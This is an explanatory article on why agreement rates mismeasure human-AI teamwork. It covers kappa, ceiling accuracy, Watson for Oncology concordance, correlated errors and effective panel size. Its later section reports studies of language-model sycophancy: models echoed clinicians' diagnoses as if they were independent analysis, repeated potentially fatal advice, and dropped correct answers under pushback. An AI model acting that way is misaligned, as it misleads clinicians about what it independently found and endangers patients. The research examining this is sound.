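# Why agreement between humans and AI is a misleading measure of how well they work together

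## What does agreement measure, and what should a human-AI team achieve?

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system advises a person, who makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way with software that analyzes scans, and loan officers with software that scores applicants. People who build, buy or study such systems often judge how well the pairing works by the agreement rate, which is the share of cases on which the human and the AI give the same answer. A high rate can be a sign of good collaboration, but the answers also match when both are wrong in the same way. They match more often when either party copies the other, so the rate can rise without the decisions getting any better.

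Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic model independently label the same 100 patients ill or well from their records, and they agree on 90. Nobody can tell how many of those 90 labels are right without a reference answer for each patient, which is the answer that counts as correct for scoring, such as a biopsy result. Two hospitals can each have 90 matches but very different numbers of correct ones.

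| Patients out of 100 | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 88 | 60 |
| Doctor and model both wrong | 2 | 30 |
| Only the doctor right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 5 |
| Matching answers | 90 | 90 |
| Doctor's correct answers | 93 | 65 |

In hospital B, the human and the AI are both wrong about 30 patients, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors. Comparison reveals an error only for the ten patients on whom they disagree, because when two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one must be wrong.

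### Counting matches

Most experiments let the person answer twice. The first answer comes before the AI's advice appears, the final answer after it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, ran such an experiment with 249 people working on multiple-choice logic questions, and tracked their reliance on the AI with two measures that are common in the field:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all decisions

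Switch fraction = decisions the person switched to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the two first disagreed

The agreement fraction leaves open which of the person's answers goes in. With first answers, it describes the overlap between two independent judges. With final answers, which is what a researcher needs in order to study reliance, it mixes that overlap with whatever the person took over from the AI. If nobody abandons an answer that already matched, the mixture has a simple form:

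Final agreement = first agreement + (1 − first agreement) × switch fraction

Suppose the doctor above now sees the model's answers and switches to them on six of the ten mismatches. The switch fraction is 0.6, and final agreement is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.96. A second doctor at first matches the model on only 60 of the 100 patients, then switches on 36 of the other 40. Final agreement is again 0.96, even though the second doctor adopted the model's answer for 36 patients and the first for only six.

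The two measures also don't capture whether the switches helped. The first doctor's six could be five corrections and one new error, which in hospital A would raise the score from 93 right to 97. They could also be one correction and five new errors, which would lower it to 89. Final agreement is 96% in both cases. The same problem appears in the experiment by He and colleagues, who set the AI to give correct advice on four of every six questions. A participant who accepted all of the advice would have had an agreement fraction of 1 but a score of four out of six. One who answered every question correctly would have had an agreement fraction of only 0.67.

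Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, deals with a different weakness, namely that some matches are luck. The formula is

κ = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C)

where P is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate that chance alone would produce. For a yes-or-no question, C = dm + (1 − d)(1 − m), with d the share of patients the doctor calls ill and m the share the model calls ill. Kappa is 1 when every answer matches and 0 when the matches are no more frequent than chance predicts. The correction can be drastic. If the doctor and the model each call just 5 patients in 100 ill, C is 0.905, so two parties handing out diagnoses at random would be expected to match on about 90 patients. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa slightly below zero.

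Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, which is how often two parties would match if they answered independently, each at their usual rate. It doesn't correct for shared mistakes, because the formula doesn't include the reference answer. If the doctor and the model in both hospitals each call 20 of the 100 patients ill, C is 0.68 and kappa is 0.69 in both hospitals. A doctor and a model that learned the same faulty rule will match more often than chance predicts, which raises their kappa. A doctor who copies all of the model's answers gets a kappa of 1.

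### What a team is for

A human-AI team can be judged by either of two standards. Augmentation means the team does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, means the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If a doctor diagnoses 80 patients correctly, the model 90, and the doctor with the model's advice 86, the team shows augmentation without complementarity. Augmentation is a reasonable standard when a doctor has to make the decision. But if the hospital could let the model decide alone, involving the doctor results in four fewer correct diagnoses.

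Both definitions compare accuracies, which an agreement rate does not include. An agreement rate combines three separate questions: whether people use the AI, whether they use it well, and whether the AI adds anything. Use is behaviour, and the switch fraction partly measures it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also classify overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, as behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Whether people use the AI well depends on which advice they follow, so measuring it requires a reference answer. Measuring what the AI adds requires knowing how the person would have done without it. For example, a model that reproduces the doctor's first answer for all 100 patients reaches perfect agreement but changes no diagnosis.

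Agreement remains popular mainly because it is easy to measure. It only requires comparing two sets of answers, while establishing a reference answer may require a biopsy, a panel of specialists or years of follow-up. For some questions, such as which of several treatments suits a patient best, there may be no undisputed reference answer.

Some researchers still report agreement even when they set out to measure something better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, meaning a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Eight of the 22 reported the agreement fraction. The review gives the same count for the switch fraction, although its appendix lists only seven studies under that measure. Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that measured reliance only through accuracy, agreement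 or switching, so these counts don't give rates for the whole field and, if anything, understate how common it is to report agreement.

They object that neither measure records whether the person decided correctly when the advice was right or when it was wrong. The agreement fraction may also be high only because the person and the AI would have given the same answers anyway. The switch fraction requires the person to answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies collected such an answer in at least part of their design, but this isn't possible when the advice is on the screen from the start. The review favours measures that sort decisions by who was right.

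### Watson for Oncology

The best-known case of using agreement to measure quality is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that suggested cancer treatments and sorted them into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". IBM developed it with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and tested it by measuring how often its suggestions matched the treatments that doctors chose, a rate the medical literature calls concordance.

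The main study came from Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's recommendations with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists, for 638 breast cancers. It reported 93% concordance and concluded that the system might help, especially at centres short of breast cancer experts. Four of the eleven authors listed IBM as their affiliation, one of them as a retiree.

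IBM had been using the result since December 2016, when an earlier version reporting 90% agreement was presented at a breast cancer symposium in San Antonio. In Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news item on that version, IBM's Andrew Norden said that the researchers had not designed the study to prove either the machine or the doctors right or wrong, but also that the 90% validated the system as useful. These two claims are hard to reconcile. Agreement was 45% for metastatic cancer, about which IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* commented, "Watson wasn't wrong." A later post, IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, listed rates from 96% for lung cancer at Manipal down to 49% for some gastric cancers at a South Korean hospital, and attributed the low figure to local guidelines and drug availability. That explanation may well be correct, but IBM treated high agreement as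 evidence for the system and never treated low agreement as evidence against it.

The 93% figure is itself questionable. Coiera (2018), a health informatics researcher, pointed out in the critique *Journal Review* that the tumour board had looked at some cases twice. In the first comparison, 73% of cases matched. Because treatments had changed since 2014, the board then reconsidered the cases that had not matched, blind to the system's suggestions, and about three quarters of them now matched. It did not reconsider the cases that had matched at first, some of which might no longer have matched, so the second figure could only stay the same or rise. IBM took the increase as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science.

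The definition of a match was also loose. Somashekhar and colleagues counted a case as concordant if the board's choice appeared anywhere under "recommended" or "for consideration", and a long enough list will contain almost any reasonable treatment. Coiera put the first-round match at 46% when only "recommended" options counted. The gap also appears outside Manipal. In a Chinese breast cancer study by Pan and colleagues, included in the systematic review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, 69% of cases matched under the loose definition and 25% under the strict one. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) later used the loose definition in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, which pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients.

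Even a stricter count of matches would not have measured how patients fared. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, imagine a hospital where the oncologists and the system both choose a treatment with poor survival. The match reassures the doctors and convinces the developers that the system works, so the mistake becomes harder to correct. Even when both pick the best treatment, the system has only confirmed what the oncologists knew. Low concordance is just as hard to interpret. In a Copenhagen pilot with 31 virtual patients, roughly a third of the suggestions matched Danish practice and another third were completely different. The Danish doctors blamed the system's American guidelines and its preference for American studies, and they may have been right, but the match rate could not confirm their explanation.

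Some of the agreement may also have come from shared training. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose treatments without seeing the system's suggestions. The one who had earlier practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose the option the system labelled "recommended" 84% of the time, against 75% for the comparison group. The difference may be noise (p = 0.1), but it is what one would expect if the doctor and the system had learned from the same clinicians.

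A more informative study, funded by IBM, came from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) argued that concordance studies lack a good gold standard, since doctors' decisions are not always the best. The researchers made 313 comparisons between the clinicians' treatment and Watson's. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both treatments without knowing which was Watson's. Of the 147 differing pairs, the panel found only Watson's option unacceptable in 47, only the clinicians' in 19, and both in 28. It accepted both in the other 53.

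Watson might have helped a patient in those 19 pairs, but a concordance rate counts them all as disagreements. The panel's verdict is an imperfect reference answer, because "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which had changed in the year or two since the patients were treated. The verdict also does not show whether the clinicians would have taken Watson's advice, so Suwanvecho and colleagues called for studies of clinicians' decisions with and without the system. The panel never rated the other 166 pairs, in which the clinicians and Watson had chosen the same treatment, so any mistakes they shared were not counted.

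## How can agreement rise while the value of a second judgement falls?

A second judgement improves a decision only where the first is wrong and the second is right. When the human or the AI copies the other's answer, they agree in cases where one would have been right and the other wrong, so agreement rises while each can correct fewer of the other's errors. The size of this loss can be calculated from the accuracy of the human and of the AI and how often they agree.

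### Four kinds of case

The patients in the two hospitals fell into four kinds, depending on whether the doctor, the model, both or neither was right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, counted the same four kinds among 952 test questions, using majority votes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 390 | 85 |
| Human wrong | 266 | 211 |

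The humans were right on 475 questions (49.9%) and the AI on 656 (68.9%). At least one of them was right on 741 (77.8%). That 77.8% is the ceiling accuracy, also called oracle accuracy, which is the score someone would get by seeing both answers and always picking the right one if there is one.

The ceiling has a simple relation to agreement. Let p be the accuracy of the human's first answers, q the accuracy of the AI's answers, A the agreement rate between the two, and s the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer. Adding p and q counts the cases that both get right twice, so the ceiling is p + q minus the share that both get right. Matching answers are either both right or identically wrong, which makes the share that both get right equal to A − s. Therefore

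Ceiling = p + q − A + s

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. In that case s is the whole share of cases that both get wrong, which is 1 minus the ceiling, and the formula becomes

Ceiling = (1 + p + q − A) ÷ 2

For the two hospitals with 90% agreement, this gives (1 + 0.93 + 0.93 − 0.90) ÷ 2 = 98% in hospital A and (1 + 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.90) ÷ 2 = 70% in hospital B.

If the human's and the AI's accuracies stay fixed, raising their agreement by two percentage points lowers the ceiling, which is the best accuracy possible from choosing between their answers, by one point. Suppose the human starts getting wrong a case that only the human got right. To keep both accuracies fixed, the human must then get right a case that only the AI got right. The two now agree on both cases, but they are both wrong on the first, so choosing between their answers can no longer give the correct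 one.

Extra agreement lowers the ceiling more when there are more than two options. If f is the fraction of jointly wrong cases in which the wrong answers are identical, each extra point of agreement lowers the ceiling by 1 ÷ (1 + f) points, which is half a point when wrong answers always match and a full point when they never do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this fraction for 2,485 pairs of language models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were accurate. At that rate, each extra point of agreement lowers the ceiling by about 0.63 points. A human and a model may give the same wrong answer less often than two models do, in which case the ceiling falls by more.

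The trade-off applies only when accuracies are fixed, because more accurate judges also agree more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) points out that two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, while for two models at 50% the minimum is 25%. The first pair also has the higher ceiling, at 99% compared with 75%. We therefore can't infer from a rise in agreement whether the ceiling rose or fell without knowing how the accuracies changed.

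### Copying

Suppose the AI sees the human's first answer to a yes-or-no question. With probability k it repeats that answer, and otherwise it gives an independent answer of its own. Take a human who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time on its own. Without copying, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so they agree on 62% and the ceiling is 94%. Copying changes the three quantities as follows:

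AI's measured accuracy = k × 0.7 + (1 − k) × 0.8

Agreement = k + (1 − k) × 0.62

Ceiling = k × 0.7 + (1 − k) × 0.94

The table gives the results, and also those for the opposite case, in which the human is the better judge.

| Human's accuracy | AI's own accuracy | Copying (k) | AI's measured accuracy | Agreement with first answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 62% | 94% |
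| 70% | 80% | 0.5 | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| 70% | 80% | 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 62% | 94% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.5 | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| 80% | 70% | 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

In the first case, someone who tests the AI's accuracy would at least notice a problem, because it falls from 80% to 70%. Going from no copying to half copying raises agreement by 19 points, which alone would lower the ceiling by 9.5 points. The ceiling actually falls by 12 points, and the other 2.5 come from the AI's lower accuracy.

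The second case is more deceptive because both agreement and the model's accuracy improve. If a hospital started feeding the doctor's diagnosis into a weaker model, agreement would rise from 62% to 100% and the model's accuracy from 70% to 80%. But the model would be more accurate only because it repeated the doctor's diagnosis, so it would never again correct one. The highest accuracy the two could reach together would fall from 94% to 80%, which is what the doctor achieves alone.

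### Who could correct whom

The two kinds of useful disagreement need separate names because they matter to different people. The human-only-right share is the share of cases in which the human could correct the AI, and the AI-only-right share is the share in which the AI could correct the human. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "opportunity" and the second "risk" because it studies when to replace an AI's answer with a human's. For a doctor deciding whether to consult a model, the AI-only-right share is the opportunity.

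A perfect chooser, who takes the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it, improves on the AI's accuracy by the share of questions only the human got right, and on the human's by the share only the AI got right. The final accuracy is the same either way, so the gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller share. In the counts by Xu and colleagues, the AI was more accurate, and a perfect chooser would gain 85 questions, or 8.9 percentage points, over the AI alone. Only the AI was right on 27.9% of questions, but most of that share just makes up for the humans' lower accuracy.

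Copying shrinks the share of cases that only the human gets right and the share that only the AI gets right by the same proportion. With the 70% human and the 80% AI, these shares start at 14% and 24%. Half copying reduces them to 7% and 12%, and full copying reduces them to zero. The gain over the better judge falls from 14 points to 7 and then to zero. If the human were the more accurate judge instead, with the same two accuracies, the shares would switch and the gain would be the same.

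How much of the overlap in errors is more than one would expect anyway? Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong on 9% of cases even if their errors are independent. Shi and colleagues subtract this baseline to get what they call excess joint error:

Excess joint error = share both wrong − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

This is the statistical covariance between the human's errors and the AI's. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. The two useful shares follow from it:

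Human-only-right share = p × (1 − q) − excess joint error

AI-only-right share = q × (1 − p) − excess joint error

Excess joint error is the share of cases where the human and the AI are both wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. At fixed accuracies, each point of it lowers three figures by one point: the share of cases where only the human is right, the share where only the AI is right, and the ceiling on their combined accuracy. In the copying model, the excess equals k × p × (1 − p), where k is the share of cases in which the AI copies the human and p is the human's accuracy. If the AI copies a 70% accurate human half the time and ends up 75% accurate, both are wrong on 18% of cases. Independent errors would give 7.5%, so the excess is 10.5 points.

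Real judges share errors even without copying. Shi and colleagues compared committees of three human raters with Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Without AI assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so the ceiling, the share on which at least one was right, was 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%, whereas independent errors at those accuracies would give 13.0%. The excess joint error is about 9 points, and without it the ceiling would have been 87%. Since these raters worked without seeing the model's answers, hard questions and common misconceptions are likelier causes than copying. Excess joint error doesn't show why errors overlap, so attributing the overlap to copying requires comparing answers given with and without sight of the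 other party's.

### Averaging numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, two judges rarely match exactly, and averaging them is an alternative to choosing between them. For this case Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error:

Error of the average = average error − spread

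All errors here are squared distances from the truth. The spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity, is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from their own mean. For two equally weighted estimates it is a quarter of the squared gap between them. Suppose the true value is 100 and the human says 90:

| AI's estimate | Average of the two | Average error | Spread | Error of the average |
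|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 105 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 95 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 150 | 120 | 1,300 | 900 | 400 |

If the true value is 100 and a human estimates 90, an AI that says 110 and an AI that copies the human's 90 are equally accurate. Averaging the human's estimate with 110 gives exactly 100, while averaging it with 90 changes nothing. The difference is smaller but still present with AI estimates of 105 and 95, which are both off by 5. Although 95 is closer to the human's answer, averaging with 105 gives a better result (97.5 rather than 92.5) because its error is in the opposite direction from the human's.

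In the last row, an AI estimate of 150 produces by far the largest spread, yet the average of the two estimates has an error of 400, compared with 100 for the human's estimate alone. The decomposition guarantees only that the error of the average is no larger than the judges' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore recommend increasing disagreement, provided that individual errors do not increase.

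The spread can never be negative, so the averaged judgement is at least as accurate as the average judge, and its advantage grows as the judges differ more. Wood and colleagues (2023) build on this result in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* to give a more general account of disagreement among models. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the idea to AI forecasters, this account also covers the logarithmic scores common in forecasting.

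Because no error can be below zero, the average error is always at least as large as the spread. We can measure the spread without knowing the right answer, so a wide gap between two estimates proves that at least one of them is badly off. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that networks fitted to the same examples can agree closely and still be wrong on others, so a narrow gap doesn't prove that either estimate is accurate. An AI that copies the person's answer is the extreme case.

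Correlated errors limit how much a decision-maker can gain by adding the AI's estimate to the human's, even if the AI's estimate is given a well-chosen, lower weight. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when a rule that uses both estimates is guaranteed to beat the human's alone, even if the relation between their errors is not known exactly. The more positively the errors correlate, the more accurate the AI and the noisier the human must be before using the AI is justified.

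### How many judges is a panel worth?

The same loss affects larger groups, where it is common to express it as an effective number of judges. The calculation uses the error correlation r, which is the excess joint error rescaled so that 1 means the two judges are wrong on exactly the same cases:

r = excess joint error ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their error by n. If every pair of judges has error correlation r, the variance falls only by a factor of

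Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For two judges, the effective number is 2 ÷ (1 + r). A human and an AI count as two judges if their errors are independent, and as one if the AI copies the human perfectly. For the human who is 70% accurate and the AI that copies half of the human's answers, r is 0.53 and the effective number is 1.3.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed for numerical estimates that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Recent work applies the idea to panels of language models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference answer. The average correlation between the models' errors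 was 0.39. By the formula, which Kohli credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, the nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the average correlation, here about 2.6.

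A panel of accurate judges can still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

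This is a reason to value a human second opinion even when an AI could give an equally accurate one. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a human committee and a model. By the formula, the two models are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges and a human-model pair to 1.42. The ceiling on the held-out questions was 74.9% for the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% for the human-model pairs. The human committees were slightly less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

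The effective number, however, measures how much independent information a panel holds relative to its size, whatever the quality of that information, and it assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their tests on the same 400 pairs of responses, the three leading models had a lower effective number than five open-weight judges (1.4 against 2.8), but their majority was right more often (93.3% of the time against 70.5%).

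### Disagreement without value

An AI can disagree with a human more often simply by getting worse, so a team should not want as much disagreement as possible, even if copying is harmful. Suppose the independent 80% AI, again paired with the 70% human, makes new mistakes on ten of every hundred cases, all ones that both had answered correctly. Agreement drops from 62% to 52% and the AI's accuracy drops to 70%, but the ceiling stays at 94% because the human still gets those ten cases right. The new disagreements are all false alarms, cases in which the AI contradicts a correct first answer from the human. They correct no mistakes, they take up the human's time, and they may lead the human to switch to a wrong answer.

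The gain over the better judge can be misleading. Before the change, the better judge scored 80% and a perfect chooser would have gained 14 points. Afterwards, both judges score 70% and a perfect chooser would gain 24 points. The apparent potential grew by ten points only because the AI got worse. A study that reports this gain should therefore also report the ceiling and both judges' accuracies.

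The ceiling can also be high when the second judgement is useless, because it is the score of a chooser who can always tell which answer is right. If a human who is 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions is paired with a coin flip, the ceiling is 90%, because the coin is right on half of the human's errors. With an AI that always gives the opposite of the human's answer, agreement is zero and the ceiling is 100%, because the AI is right whenever the human is wrong. Yet its answers are as useless as a copy of the human's, since anyone who knows the human's answer already knows the AI's. Neither the coin nor this AI helps the chooser tell which answer is right. Even with a competent AI, real teams rarely reach the ceiling.

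Experiments with groups of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, confirm that disagreement alone is a poor guide to how much a group improves on its best member. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested ten measures of how differently the members of a group err. In simulations that held individual accuracy roughly constant and made all pairs about equally dependent, every measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with this improvement. On real breast cancer data, with 14,700 groups of three classifiers and no such controls, the correlations never exceeded 0.47. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" there, but noted that there was little improvement to predict. In one example they constructed, three classifiers are each right on 60% of cases and their errors are slightly negatively correlated,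 but their majority vote is right on only 57%, because in too many cases just one classifier is right and the other two outvote it.

The ceiling is too low in one respect, because it applies only to choosing between the two original answers. People who discuss a case can also reach an answer that neither had at first. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including five that both get wrong. Choosing perfectly between their answers would solve 20. A team could solve the other five only by combining what its members know. In the paper's example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI detects no cancer. The radiologist examines the region of the scan on which the AI based its answer, considers the patient's history, and concludes that the tumour is benign.

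When the radiologist and the AI give different wrong answers, the disagreement gives the radiologist a reason to check the case again. On a yes-or-no question, or after the AI has copied the radiologist's diagnosis, their wrong answers are the same, so nothing prompts that check.

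## What happens to the AI's judgement when it sees the human's answer first?

The copying model above assumed that an AI repeats the human's answer some fixed fraction of the time. Real language models also copy, some far more than others. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a language model's tendency to side with a user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct. Sycophancy raises agreement and lowers the number of human errors the AI can catch, although a sycophantic AI may still tell the user something useful.

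### Echoed diagnoses

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured copying on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, each describing a hard-to-diagnose patient and giving the final diagnosis. The researchers removed all the doctors' reasoning from each record and gave the rest to eight language models in 21 configurations. Some configurations used the same model and differed only in how much it reasoned before answering.

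The researchers ran each configuration on every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In one, the model saw only the case. In another, it also saw an expert's next steps and a list of possible diagnoses that always included the correct one. In the misleading condition, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from that list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. Whenever they included a clinician's notes, they also instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

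The models still copied from the expert's list, naming at least three of its diagnoses in 93.5% of runs after seeing it, compared with 65.8% when working alone. Some overlap is expected without copying, because two competent judges of the same patient will often think of the same diseases. For next steps, such as tests to order, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The proportion of the expert's diagnoses that a model repeated rose by 11 percentage points for one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 49 for Qwen3-80B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

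Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from ordinary sycophancy, which a user can see because the chatbot openly agrees. Here the model included the copied diagnoses in a list that it presented as its own analysis, so a doctor may mistake them for independent confirmation.

The expert's notes raised the share of runs in which the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, with a significant increase in all 21 configurations. The misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points on average, with a significant drop in 14 configurations. The losses ranged from none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 29.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

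Comparing the gain with the loss does not show that giving the AI the doctor's notes helps on balance, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. A model could gain 20 points just by repeating the list. Some of the gain may reflect better reasoning, and the correct diagnosis also reached first place more often in every configuration. But Lopez and colleagues could not separate reasoning from repeating the list, because the answer was in the prompt. Either way, the clinician in this condition did not need the AI to supply a diagnosis they already had.

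In the misleading condition, the clinician's list never included the correct diagnosis, so each run in which the AI named it was a chance to correct the clinician's error. For GPT-5 without reasoning, the misleading notes reduced these chances from 75.5 to 65.1 per 100 runs. The test was fairly mild, because the researchers only removed the correct diagnosis and did not add a wrong one.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Models sometimes propose such steps without being shown them, so the increase over what they suggest alone measures echoing better. The average proportion of harmful steps in a run rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o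 and by at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Models that always yield and models that never do

In a follow-up test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with the model. They used runs in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis. The clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and for a plausible but wrong one if it had picked correctly. A good partner would change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

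Some models often switched their answers whether they were wrong or right. GPT-4o switched in 100% of the runs where it was wrong and 97% of those where it was right. Others rarely did. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the Qwen model above, switched in 12% of the runs where it was wrong and 7% of those where it was right.

Suppose a clinician and a model disagree about 100 patients. The model is right about 60 of them and the clinician is right about the other 40. The clinician always argues for their own diagnosis, and the model switches its answer at the rates from the test.

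| Model | Switches when wrong | Switches when right | Patients on whom it ends up agreeing | Patients on whom it ends up correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 98 | 42 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 94% | 75% | 82 | 53 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 6% | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 12% | 7% | 9 | 61 |

The model that agreed with the clinician most often had the fewest correct final answers. GPT-4o started with 60 correct diagnoses out of 100 but abandoned almost all of them, so its final answers nearly matched the clinician's. Qwen3-80B-Thinking kept its 60 but adopted almost none of the clinician's correct answers on the other 40. A perfect partner would switch on only those 40 patients and be correct on all 100.

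A model's concession is useful to the clinician only if it happens more often when the clinician is right. Before the argument, the clinician is right on 40% of these patients. Among the patients on whom GPT-4o concedes, the clinician is right on 41%, so its concession is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. With GPT-5 with reasoning, the figure is 74%, but that model concedes on only 14 patients. Its first answer is still useful as a second opinion, but arguing with it rarely helps.

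Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis made some models more likely to accept it and others less likely. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the alternative and in 17% when the clinician just asserted it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of runs with reasons and 74% without. Nearly all models resisted implausible alternatives better than plausible ones. Even so, when the clinician suggested a diagnosis that an experienced doctor would not have considered, GPT-4o gave up the correct one for it 79% of the time.

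### Remedies

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model, so Lopez and colleagues looked for remedies that only change how people use it. The simplest was to put a statement of low confidence before the clinician's notes. They also tried telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and tried both together.

With each of the three versions, GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading notes. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly above the 70.5% the model reached alone. None of the versions removed the benefit of expert notes, so a hospital could attach the statement to every query. This matters because doctors who are wrong often don't know it.

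The prompts worked less well on the ranking of diagnoses and on the most dangerous advice. For GPT-5 and Gemini, they did little to move the correct diagnosis back into first place. Without the prompts, GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run. With them, it repeated between 37% and 52%, depending on the prompt, so one of them made the problem worse.

More reasoning helped some models. It cut the number of points GPT-5 lost to misleading notes from 10.4 to between 1.7 and 4.4. The Claude models showed no such pattern, and more reasoning also made GPT-5 stubborn, as the table above shows.

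Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all configurations, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one run and 5.3% passed the filter. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a doctor who runs the model once would see fewer of these steps than appear across 20 runs. The filter also can't remove harmful steps that a model repeats in most runs. With Meta's LLaMA 3.3, a third of the potentially fatal steps still passed, and on average the filter also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

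For models that yield easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before the clinician enters any reasoning.

### A trial with practising doctors

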